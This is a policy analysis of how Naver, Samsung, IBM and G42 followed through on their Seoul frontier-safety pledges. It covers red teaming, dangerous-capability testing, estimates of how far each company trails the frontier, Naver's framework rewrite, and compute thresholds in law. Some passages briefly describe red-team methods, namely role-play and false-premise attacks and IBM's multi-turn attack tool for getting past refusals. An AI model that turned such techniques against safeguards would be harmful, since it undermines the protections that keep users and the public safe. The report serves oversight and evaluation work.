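Naver formed its red team in the first half of 2021. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, from April 2024, its members chose topics such as social bias and illegal activities and attacked the model with role-play and false premises. Naver then used the responses in further training. In one test, the team asked the model whether it was curious about what would happen if someone sprayed hydrochloric acid on passers-by, and the model declined to answer. The refusal was a good result for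 a red team, but the test didn't measure how much chemistry the model knows.

Naver also reported that HyperCLOVA X scored an average of 67.32 on truthfulness and bias, six or seven points above Meta's Llama 2. That month, about 700 members of the public attacked models from Naver and three other Korean companies at a government event. Naver planned further red teaming with outside researchers.

Naver already had staff, attack methods and a way to turn failures into training data before it made the pledge. To show that it gained something from its framework, Naver would need to point to a new kind of test, such as laboratory troubleshooting or hacking challenges, or to dated records of its quarterly reviews. The AI Safety Center may have added staff for such work, but Naver founded it in 2026, two years after the pledge.

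Samsung has described its process in slightly more detail since publishing its framework. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated in June 2026, lists the risks that Samsung evaluates in generative AI with help from an AI Red Team. These include malfunctions, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias, misuse of what a model generates, and "dangerous information", which could cover instructions for making weapons.

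Samsung doesn't define the term there or report any scores. If the red team asks for a dangerous recipe and records whether the model provides it, the test measures refusals. To measure capability, someone would also have to judge whether the recipe would work.

IBM has published more of its tools. *Granite trust, safety and security* describes how IBM attacks its Granite language models with ARES, an open-source red-teaming framework from IBM Research. ARES can send a single hostile prompt or adapt its attack over several turns. IBM also offers Granite Guardian, a set of separate models that screen prompts and responses for harmful content, bias, hallucinations and attempts to get around safeguards. Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard for this kind of filter.

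The GuardBench result shows that the filter works well, but anyone who downloads Granite can run it without the filter. ARES is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because getting past refusals is part of elicitation. IBM could use it to ask Granite laboratory questions with known answers and score the responses for accuracy. IBM would still need specialists to choose the questions, and it might have to retrain the model to get its best performance.

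IBM also claims that Granite outperforms similar models on "core safety benchmarks". Its product page has no score for biological or hacking ability, though such pages are unlikely to include one.

### Staff, audits and certificates

G42 published a transparency report within a year of its framework, as promised, and the report describes a growing organisation. A responsible AI team carries out risk assessments, trained "ambassadors" work in the business units, and a committee reviews frontier models and sensitive uses. An executive council sits above them. In October 2025 it was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much. G42 also reported that 92% of its full-time employees had taken a basic course on AI risks, ethics and the EU AI Act.

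These people may not know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The closest thing to hands-on training in the report is QudraTech, a programme that teaches Emiratis to label data and red-team language models. It had 130 annotators, and 94% of participants had no previous experience with AI. They could be very good at finding offensive answers in Gulf dialects, but testing a model for dangerous biology capabilities requires people who have worked in a laboratory.

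The external audits were still planned in October 2025, but they weren't late because the framework was less than a year old. A second transparency report would have been due around October 2026, though G42's report page features the 2025 edition.

G42's newer partnerships are mostly about governance. *Abu Dhabi's G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025) describes a research foundation that G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI launched in Paris the day before the summit there. *G42 partners with Credo AI to advance responsible AI* (TechIntelPro, 2026) reports that a year later, at the India AI Impact Summit, G42 agreed to work with the governance company Credo AI on frameworks, risk-monitoring tools and education. Either partnership might help G42 keep better track of its models, but neither article describes its partnership as a programme for testing them for dangerous capabilities.

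IBM has completed an outside audit, which G42 had only promised to do. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the certification company Schellman examined the management system for Granite against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and found no failures to meet it. The process took less than three months. Samsung's home-appliance division obtained a certificate under the same standard in 2023.

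Such a certificate shows that an outsider has checked a company's AI policies and safeguards. An auditor can confirm that IBM follows its testing procedure without asking whether the procedure should cover biological weapons. The certificate still has some value, because published frameworks usually have no outside check. IBM has better evidence that it follows its modest procedures than G42 has that it follows its much more demanding ones.

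### How much came from the pledge?

Dates rule out the pledge as the cause of some of this work and leave it possible for the rest.

| Evidence | What it covers | Timing | Did the pledge cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver's red team | Refusals, bias and illegal activities | Since 2021 | No |
| Samsung's ISO certificate | Management of AI in appliances | 2023 | No |
| G42's QudraTech programme | Data labelling and red teaming | Launched in May 2024, the month of the pledge | Unlikely |
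| G42's AraGen | Quality of answers in Arabic | After the pledge, before the framework | Unlikely |
| IBM's guardrail models | Screening of prompts and responses | In use by the time of IBM's February 2025 post | Unlikely |
| G42's X-Risks Leaderboard | Cyber, chemical and biological risks | Launched with the framework | Probably |
| Samsung's AI Red Team | Consumer harms and "dangerous information" | Start date not given | Unclear |
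| Safety work on Jais 2 and Jais 3 | Offensive language and refusals | After the framework | No visible link |

Inception and MBZUAI launched the AraGen leaderboard in December 2024, seven months after the pledge, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the pledge led to it. CXO Insight Middle East's *Inception and MBZUAI launch AraGen Leaderboard with first generative tasks* (2024) presents AraGen as a better way to evaluate Arabic models, which a company selling such models would want anyway.

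The X-Risks Leaderboard is the strongest evidence that a framework led to testing, because G42 linked it to its framework and launched both on the same day. METR and SaferAI had also advised G42 on the framework, so the company had recently been in contact with experts in the field. But G42 had another motive too. It depended on American chips, whose export the US government controlled, so it had good reason to look like a safe customer.

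Samsung says its framework fulfills the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name. It may be using the pledge's name loosely to mean those commitments. If not, Samsung may have written its framework to satisfy a broader business pledge, which would help explain why the document has no thresholds for severe risks.

Gauthier and Leist explain IBM's certification mainly as a way to build trust among business customers, including banks, hospitals and public bodies. These customers would have wanted reliable, well-documented models even without the Seoul summit.

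### No tests, or no published tests?

A company that reports no dangerous capability tests may not have run any, or may have kept the results private. Commercial and security concerns can justify some secrecy, but a company can publish a total score without publishing the answers, and a low score on a weapons test is reassuring.

The absence of published results is stronger evidence that a company ran no tests if the company would have been likely to publish them. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company ran tests, and thinks that a company that ran them would have published a result with probability p. If nothing appears, the probability that it ran none rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (2 − p). That is 83% if the chance of publication was 80%, but only 56% if it was 20%.

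These figures are invented, but G42 resembles the first case because it announced a public leaderboard. Naver, Samsung and IBM are closer to the second, since none of them promised to publish results. Their silence on a product page or an ethics page is especially weak evidence. Leaving this ability out of a technical report that covered many others would be stronger evidence.

G42 also said in its announcement that it had a test suite, so somebody probably ran at least a few tests. An observer who starts with an 80% chance that G42 ran tests, instead of even odds, would conclude from the same silence that there is a 56% chance it ran none. A third possibility is that Inception ran some tests for the launch and then stopped. This fits the record best, because it explains both the announcement and the leaderboard's absence from the transparency report.

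Dated records would settle whether the four companies gained the ability to test. G42 keeps a repository of its models, including every risk assessment and testing procedure, so an outside auditor could confirm which tests it ran and when, without G42 publishing any scores. Naver could give the dates of its quarterly reviews and name the tests it used. Samsung could explain whether its testers check dangerous information for accuracy or only count refusals. IBM could share the list of risks and controls that Schellman examined. Only a company that had tested, even in private, could produce such records, and it could do so quickly, perhaps in confidence to a government institute.

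Outsiders can also look for signs that are hard to fake. A company that takes biological testing seriously has to hire biologists or pay an organisation that employs them. The most convincing sign would be a company delaying or changing a release because of a test result, since a company that adopted testing only for show would have little reason to let a result delay its product.

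## How long does a claim to be far from the frontier stay true?

When a company writes that its models are far from the frontier, it may mean that they are well behind today's best model, or that they are below a fixed level of danger, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The best model improves every few months but the fixed level doesn't change, so a company can stay a year behind the leaders indefinitely and still pass that level a year after they do.

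Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, could truthfully say that it trailed the frontier even though its GLM-5.3 model could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model at hacking and scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

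A claim that one tested version of a model is below a threshold can stay true for years if nobody retrains the model or gives it new tools. A claim about "our models" also covers the company's future releases, so it needs an expiry date.

### Estimating the date

If leading models passed a threshold at date t and a company trails them by L months, the company's models will pass it at about t + L.

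For biological weapons, a reasonable t is 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons, though it had not determined that the model could. I use this date because a company claiming to be below the threshold has to be able to rule the capability out. Anthropic had released its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 87 days earlier and had considered it "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

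*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides values for L. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These lags grow by a day every day until the company releases a better model, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December.

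| Lag behind the best public models | Expected date of reaching Opus 4's level |
|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 25 July 2025 |
| 175 days (Amazon Ergo at release) | 13 November 2025 |
| 12 months (invented) | May 2026 |
| 24 months (invented) | May 2027 |

The first row applies a lag from 2026 to an event in 2025, but older data support it. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. On 25 July 2025, 64 days after Opus 4's release, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model that scores 145.8. The exact match with the first row is luck, since the two scores' uncertainty ranges mostly overlap and an open-weight DeepSeek model had come within about a point of Opus 4 after six days.

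By early December 2026, more than eighteen months had passed since the release of Opus 4. On this estimate, a company less than eighteen months behind the leaders could no longer assume its models were below Anthropic's threshold and would need to test them.

The formula assumes that L stays the same, and the evidence on that is mixed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by the summer of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag would shrink if both trends continued. But Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at about three months in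 October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever recorded. The institute cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains.

Because the lag is uncertain, a company should use the shortest plausible estimate. If it thinks it is nine to fifteen months behind, its claim to be below the level of Opus 4 should expire in February 2026 rather than August. If this proves too cautious, the company will have run an unnecessary round of inexpensive tests.

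### Where the companies stand

To use the formula, a company needs to know its lag. One way to estimate it is with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. The scores below are from summer 2026. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the scores for the three leading models, and *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports those for the Korean models.

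| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 60 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | 57 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 |
| Upstage | 37 |
| SK Telecom | 35 |
| LG AI Research | 31 |
| Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 | Not in these comparisons |

The four Korean developers in the table were competing in a government project to build national AI models. Motif, a small company that joined late, had the highest index score of the four, but the government eliminated it in August. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) attributes this mainly to low marks for usability. It also reports that Motif's model did about as well as those of global technology companies at coding and at carrying out tasks as an agent. Both skills are useful for hacking, so Motif's size and its 13-point deficit would be poor reasons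 to skip a hacking test.

The government was also raising its support to about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips for each remaining team and considering a separate effort to build frontier-level models. Some developers now behind the leaders therefore have government help to catch up.

Naver had taken part in the first round of the project, but the Ministry of Science and ICT published no score for its model. There is slightly more evidence about G42. On the MMLU knowledge test, the larger Jais 2 model, from December 2025, scored about ten points below METR's reference score for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If the two scores are comparable, Jais 2 was at least nineteen months behind on that test. Eleven months later, Jais 3 was so much better than Jais 2 at terminal tasks that a lag estimated from the older model would have been badly out of date.

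Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Samsung's on-device models are probably further behind, because phones are more limited than graphics cards, but their small size may still delay a capability by only a year or two. IBM compares Granite mainly with similar models, so those comparisons are little help in judging how far it is behind the leading models.

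This information is not enough to calculate when any of the four companies' claims will stop being true. The companies could calculate this themselves by running a few public benchmarks and finding the oldest leading model with the same scores.

### What general scores miss

A model's lag in general ability may differ from its lag in a dangerous capability. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 142.0, only 1.4 points below Opus 4, yet Anthropic considered Sonnet comfortably below its threshold and could not say the same of Opus 4. Anthropic relied on specific evidence, including Opus 4's better results on tasks about acquiring viruses and more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert testers. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3, higher than either, and OpenAI judged it below its own High threshold, though the two companies define their thresholds differently, so this comparison is loose.

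The lag also depends on which skill a test measures and how. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in general ability from January 2026, compared with Barry's figure of six to seven months for hacking. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by almost seven on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI gives less weight to the second figure because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that its results apply only to hacking, so a company cannot use them to estimate when its models will reach a biological threshold.

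### Falling costs

Lack of money holds some companies back for less time than it might seem, because the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the yearly fall that range from about threefold on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, which is towards the low end of that range, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two.

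For example, AISI reports that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents.

These are the costs of running models, and training one costs far more. But for a company that can license or download a capable model, running costs may be the main obstacle. If they fall 13-fold a year, a company with one hundredth of a leader's budget can afford to run models of the same capability 1.8 years later (ln(100) ÷ ln(13)), which is about March 2027 if counted from the release of Opus 4. A company that considers itself too small to have dangerous models should therefore treat its budget as a reason to delay testing, and set a date for it.

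### Building on someone else's weights

A company can also cut most of its lag by starting from another developer's model. Suppose its own models are 24 months behind the frontier, the best open-weight model is three months behind, and adapting that model takes two months. The company's effective lag would then fall from 24 months to five, and no one could have predicted that drop from its earlier test results.

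Borrowing weights is ordinary practice, as a dispute over Naver's model showed. On 15 January 2026, the ministry removed Naver Cloud, the Naver subsidiary competing in the national project, for failing its originality requirement. The model, from the HyperCLOVA X family, used open-source encoders, which convert video and audio into a form the rest of the model can process. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that the vision encoder came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

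The project's rules required each team to train its own weights from scratch. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026) quotes the ministry as objecting that Naver had used the outside weights "in a frozen state", without further training. Digital Today reports that Naver had fine-tuned them, but the vice minister's answers in both articles support the first account. He also said that using outside encoders was common during development and that the licence was not a problem.

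Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part made up only a small share of the model. The ministry received this explanation too late to consider it. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, Naver accepted the decision and chose not to rejoin the project.

The ruling was about originality, so it isn't evidence that Naver's model was dangerous. A vision encoder doesn't teach a language model chemistry, but it lets the model interpret images, and a model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may be more helpful in a laboratory than its text scores suggest. Naver therefore had reason to repeat its tests after adding the encoder, whatever share of the weights the encoder made up. Its 2026 framework acknowledges that services now combine Naver's own models with external ones.

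Jais 3's developers adapted a whole existing model, MBZUAI's K2 Horizon. G42 was using a partner's work, but the previous Jais generation still gave no reason to expect the resulting jump in capability. The screening rule in G42's framework would handle this well if the company applied it to the finished model, because the rule depends on scores, regardless of who did the training.

### When to test again

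Naver's 2024 framework and METR's template both combine a calendar with a measure of progress.

| | When time passes | When the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, hyperscale AI | No evaluation cycle | No trigger in the evaluation schedule |
| Naver, frontier AI | Every three months | Sixfold rise in performance |
| METR, inexpensive stage | Scores and forecasts to an auditor every three to six months | Benchmarks during development and before release |
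| METR, intensive stage | At least every six months | Fourfold rise in effective compute |

Naver's three-month review interval is stricter than the six-month one. Anthropic's position on biological weapons changed in 87 days, a change that a quarterly review would probably have caught and a six-monthly one could have missed. But Naver promised quarterly reviews only for frontier AI, and the standard for that category rises as the leading models improve. A Naver model could improve every year, pass Anthropic's 2025 threshold and still have no evaluation cycle, because other companies had better models.

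METR avoids this by fixing its general limits to a date, such as early 2024. Those limits are now low. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company that built its products on gpt-oss-120b would therefore almost certainly have had to begin intensive testing, however far it was behind the leading companies at the time.

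The two measures of progress rarely matter for a company that improves steadily. METR's fourfold trigger takes effect before its six-month date only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, and Naver's sixfold trigger needs far faster growth. The measures matter when progress is sudden, such as when a company adopts someone else's model. METR's rule applies to any model "trained with at least 4× more effective compute" than the last one the company evaluated, so it covers an adopted model regardless of who paid for the training. Naver also suggests computing power as an indicator, but doesn't specify whose. If its staff counted only the computing power Naver had used, adopting a powerful downloaded model would barely raise the total.

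Neither measure would reliably catch a model that gains an image encoder or a web browser, since these can add a new ability with little extra training. METR repeats the intensive evaluation every six months partly because developers can improve a finished model this way. For a company still in the inexpensive stage, a simpler rule would be to rerun the benchmarks whenever it releases a model, changes the weights of an existing one, or connects one to a new tool, and to suspend the old claim until it has the new scores.

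## Did the early frameworks guide later models?

Most rules in a safety framework from a company behind the frontier are for models it hasn't built yet, so they can guide those models only if they are still in force when the company builds them. Naver replaced its first framework just over two years after publishing it, and the new one has no category for frontier models. Samsung and G42 have not visibly changed theirs. IBM signed a European code of practice, but there is no sign that it has written its own framework for severe risks.

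### The case for writing rules early

The idea of planning for stronger models is older than the Seoul commitments. The UK government's 2023 guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, put "responsible capability scaling" first among its nine recommended processes. Companies that follow this process plan how to manage the more dangerous risks of more capable models before those risks appear.

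A company whose best model can't help anyone make a pathogen loses nothing by promising to hold back a later model that can. Two years later, keeping that promise might delay a product the company has already advertised, and the managers who have to agree to the delay will know what the company would lose.

A framework can also settle in advance who makes the decision. Putting those people in place can take months. G42's executive council for responsible AI was still preparing to start work eight months after the framework came out. A company that waits for a worrying test result before choosing who will deal with it may lose those months while customers are already using the model.

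Critics can check a company against the rules it has published. Because xAI had published its draft framework, Stelling and colleagues could report that the company had dropped its specific thresholds and that Grok 4 had exceeded them. Legislators can also reuse published ideas. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks that include thresholds for catastrophic risk. The leading developers deserve most of the credit for that precedent, since Naver, Samsung and IBM had no thresholds.

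### The case against

An unused rule is also easy to delete, because no decision about a model depends on it yet and few people notice the change. As the company's models improve, its staff learn how much of a burden the rule would be. They can then rewrite it shortly before it would apply, in which case the company would have kept its promise only while it had no effect.

Naver's lag behind the leading companies is unknown, but two hypothetical lags show how long a framework might need to last. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic added stronger protections against biological misuse. A company 24 months behind the leaders would reach that model's level in about May 2027, so a rule written in June 2024 would have to last 35 months to be in force by then. Naver's first framework lasted just under 25 months. A company only 12 months behind would have reached that level in May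 2026, about two months before Naver replaced its framework.

A framework that never changed would soon be useless, because tests become too easy and new dangers appear. Some updates also add to a company's commitments. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version of Google DeepMind's framework as covering more kinds of risk and refining how the company assesses them. When a company rewrites its framework, the important questions are whether the old triggers survive in some form and, if they don't, whether the company explains why.

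### What Naver kept and what it dropped

Naver published AI Safety Framework 2.0 on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. The new text is longer than the old one, and its subject is very different.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, by technological level and purpose | AI services, including those that combine Naver's models with outside ones |
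| Severe risks | Loss of human control; misuse, including biochemical weapons | No loss-of-control category; no mention of weapons; a general aim of protecting life and physical safety |
| Frontier tier | Yes | None |
| Timing | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance, for frontier AI | Impact assessment before launch for the highest-risk services; safety evaluations continue after launch |
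| Rule against release | Withhold a general-purpose system until it has the safeguards it needs; never deploy a high-risk special-purpose one | No explicit rule; Naver decides whether a service "meets our safety standards" |
| Named test sets | Three Korean datasets | None |
| Responsibility | Future AI Center, risk management working group, board | Service teams; AI Safety Center and risk management working group; board |
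| Reporting | Parts of its dataset research | Regular reports on safety activities and outcomes |

Naver now classifies risks by who might suffer and what they might lose. The groups are users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". For each group, Naver considers life and physical safety, economic value, and unjust discrimination, which gives nine categories. A chatbot that helped someone make a weapon would threaten the lives of other members of society, so the new framework doesn't exclude severe misuse. But the categories describe harms rather than abilities, so a tester couldn't learn from them that the model's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work is worth measuring.

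In the second step, Naver decides how much attention a service gets. It first checks whether the service belongs to a "special domain", an area in which Korean law recognises high-impact AI. If it does, and its expected impact is high, Naver assesses that impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service afterwards. For a service in the general domain with a high expected impact, Naver sets up safety measures in advance to suit the context. A service with a narrow use and a low impact gets basic measures, then improvements after launch.

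This is a problem for finding dangerous capabilities, because general-purpose assistants are the main worry and Naver's highest category is for special domains. Suppose one of its assistants could help a novice work out why pathogen experiments failed. Under the 2024 rules, if staff had noticed the danger, Naver would have had to hold back the assistant until its safeguards improved. Under the new rules, the assistant would normally fall in the middle category, where Naver must take suitable measures but does not explicitly promise to delay the launch.

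The highest category may also be empty. In January 2026, the Korean government said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). It gave Level 4 self-driving cars as an example of a service that might qualify later. In July, Seungmin Helen Lee's analysis for the Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), found that the definition was still unclear. Unless Naver applies the category more widely than the government does, it has twice published a framework whose strictest review covered none of its own products, since HyperCLOVA X was probably exempt from the quarterly reviews too.

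Naver has improved the organisation behind its framework. In March 2026 it founded an AI Safety Center under the executive in charge of corporate responsibility. The centre works on AI safety across the company and trains the teams that run each service, but is supposed to remain independent of them. The board already had final oversight in 2024. Naver has since added permanent staff between the board and the service teams, and stated clearly that the service teams have to carry out the framework themselves.

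Some of this follows from the earlier text. In the closing section of the 2024 framework, which probably dates from that year, Naver promised to build the framework into CHEC, its internal ethics consultation process, and to give its safety governance "concrete shape". It has done both. The new version, CHEC 2.0, covers safety as well as ethics, from planning a service to evaluating it after launch.

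Naver applied CHEC 2.0 to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, and said it had reviewed safety at every stage from design to launch, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). This is the best evidence that Naver's early work guided a later product, but it concerns only the review process, since Naver did not say what it tested or found.

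In the closing section, Naver also said it planned to work closely with the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. But in version 2.0 it names the Korean AI Safety Institute, a Korean standards association and the UN Global Compact as partners, and doesn't mention the Forum among them.

### Do Naver's reasons explain the changes?

Naver gives three reasons for rewriting the framework. The first is its strategy of adding AI to its existing services, such as search and shopping. The same model can be riskier in one service than in another, so Naver wants to look beyond the model to how people use it. This is a good reason to add a review of services, but it doesn't explain why Naver removed the review of models. The company could have kept a short capability check for each model and then assessed each service that used it.

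The second reason is that many services now combine several models, some from outside developers. Naver's policy lead, Song Dae-seop, told the forum in Seoul that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people on a mixture of models. He is right that a combination can create risks that no single model has, but it also makes testing each model more useful, because an outside model may be much stronger than Naver's own. Naver won't know which dangerous capabilities it has brought into a service unless it tests the model or has a reliable report from the developer.

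Naver's third reason is the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver took the special domain in its new text from the law's category of high-impact AI. The law also has a separate category for the most powerful models, called high-performance AI. Naver left that category out, although its old frontier tier was much closer to it than to high-impact AI.

Naver says it refined the misuse risks from 2024 into the new list of service risks. It doesn't explain why it dropped loss of control. A shopping assistant doesn't pose that danger, but the change came just as Naver began launching agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Naver acknowledges in the closing pages that agents may create risks "that need to be newly defined", but sets no date or test for defining them.

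The old rules had little practical value. If the quarterly schedule had applied to one of Naver's models from the start, eight reviews would have been due before July 2026, and Naver mentions none in the new framework. The sixfold trigger had no agreed measure, and the rules set no threshold to compare a result with. Naver therefore gave up a promise to look for danger rather than a working test for it. Under that promise, critics could still ask, for example, when Naver would consider one of its models to be frontier AI, which they can no longer do under the new text.

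Naver mainly runs search, shopping and advertising, so it should spend most of its safety effort on errors, fraud and discrimination in those services. Version 2.0 of its framework is better suited to that work but weaker on severe risks. METR credited the 2024 framework with five of its nine elements. By the same criteria, version 2.0 would probably have three or four, because Naver has dropped its rule against deployment and replaced a fixed schedule with a looser one.

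Naver's case supports part of the argument for precedent. The company kept and expanded its arrangements for assigning responsibility, probably because it could use them straight away for ordinary products. The capability rules had no use until a much stronger model came along, and they disappeared before then.

### Samsung, G42 and IBM

Samsung updated its AI ethics pages on 26 June 2026 and still links to its AI Safety Framework. It says it announced the framework around the Paris summit and doesn't mention a revision. In the surrounding material, which has changed, Samsung now describes a governance council drawn from its AI strategy, research and compliance staff, among others. The council reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. The framework had named only the AI Strategy Team and "various related departments".

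Samsung's list of generative AI risks, which includes "dangerous information", also covers more than the framework's benchmarks do. In its ethics principles, Samsung promises to prevent risks "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose". It could apply that principle by setting a capability threshold, but it has not done so.

G42's framework appears to be unchanged, so unlike Naver, the company has kept its biological and cyber thresholds. In February 2026, G42's *Publications* page still listed the framework with the date 5 February 2025, and in May the framework's own page offered it for download with no mention of a new version. G42 also still cited the framework as one of its achievements when it announced its partnership with Credo AI in 2026.

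It is less clear whether G42 completed its implementation plan. The first phase, which included the governance structures, should have ended around August 2025. In its October 2025 report, G42 described its new committees and listed 23 responsible AI initiatives, many under way and the rest scheduled. This covers much of the governance work, but the company didn't say that the phase was complete.

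The second phase, which included monitoring, was due to end around February 2026. In October, G42 was still putting its monitoring and incident-reporting procedures in place. In February, the newest item on its publications list was the October report, so G42 had not announced there that the phase had finished on time.

G42 did go beyond its framework in one useful way, by requiring teams to complete a risk assessment before they start developing an AI system. Assessments of frontier models go to the frontier committee. If the team cannot reduce the risk enough, "the project does not proceed". The committees must also approve a system before launch. Reviewing a project at the planning stage can keep the company from paying to train a model it would later have to withhold.

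The rule's one obvious chance to guide later models was Jais 3, the much stronger family that G42's subsidiary helped develop and released 21 months after the framework. G42 may have reviewed the models privately, but there is no public evidence that the thresholds affected them.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists IBM as a signatory to the European Union's Code of Practice, along with Cohere and most of the leading American developers. Naver, Samsung and G42 are not listed as signatories. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. All developers of general-purpose models can use the first two, but the third is relevant only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

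As far as the public record shows, signing the Code did not lead IBM to adopt a severe-risk framework. METR's December 2025 list still did not include IBM, five months after the Commission published the Code. In its later material on Granite, IBM stresses openness, security and governance, much as it did in February 2025.

Unlike IBM's own post, the Code it signed requires the company to define measurable levels of risk for each systemic risk if one of its models ever falls under the safety chapter. At least one must be a level that the model hasn't reached. These provisions have no effect for now, like Naver's old frontier tier, but unlike Naver, IBM can't rewrite them. It could withdraw from the Code, but the duties in the AI Act would still apply, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code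 of Practice* (2025).

### How the compute thresholds work

Korea and California both identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. Both set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. This is the total over all of training, but some summaries, including the Stimson Center analysis, wrongly describe it as operations per second.

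A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 167 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11)). It would reach 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, after about 17 trillion. Meta reported training its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. A company behind the frontier could plausibly reach the European threshold with a large model, but it would need a far bigger project to reach the other two.

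| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

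Korea's test includes the computing figure, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the duties as a risk management plan and measures to protect users. A draft notice under the law adds rules on managing incidents and deadlines for reporting, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, so it could apply to IBM or G42 as well as the two Korean companies.

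So far the clause has had little effect. In January 2026 the government believed that no model anywhere met the clause's criteria. It also promised not to investigate or penalize companies for at least a year, until January 2027 or later. After that, a company that ignored an order to correct a violation could be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300). In an analysis for the Stimson Center, Lee calls this too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies.

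SB 53's requirements are much closer to the Seoul commitments. A large developer of frontier models must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the wording that METR reproduces. The framework must explain how the developer sets and uses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied to Naver, the company would have had to justify removing the frontier tier, whereas it explained only why it had added a review of services.

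Naver, Samsung and IBM all have far more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the computing threshold decides whether the full duties apply to them. None of the three has announced a model above it. California's law counts the computing used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so it might apply to a company that adapts another developer's very large model. That would matter for companies that switch from their own models to another developer's weights.

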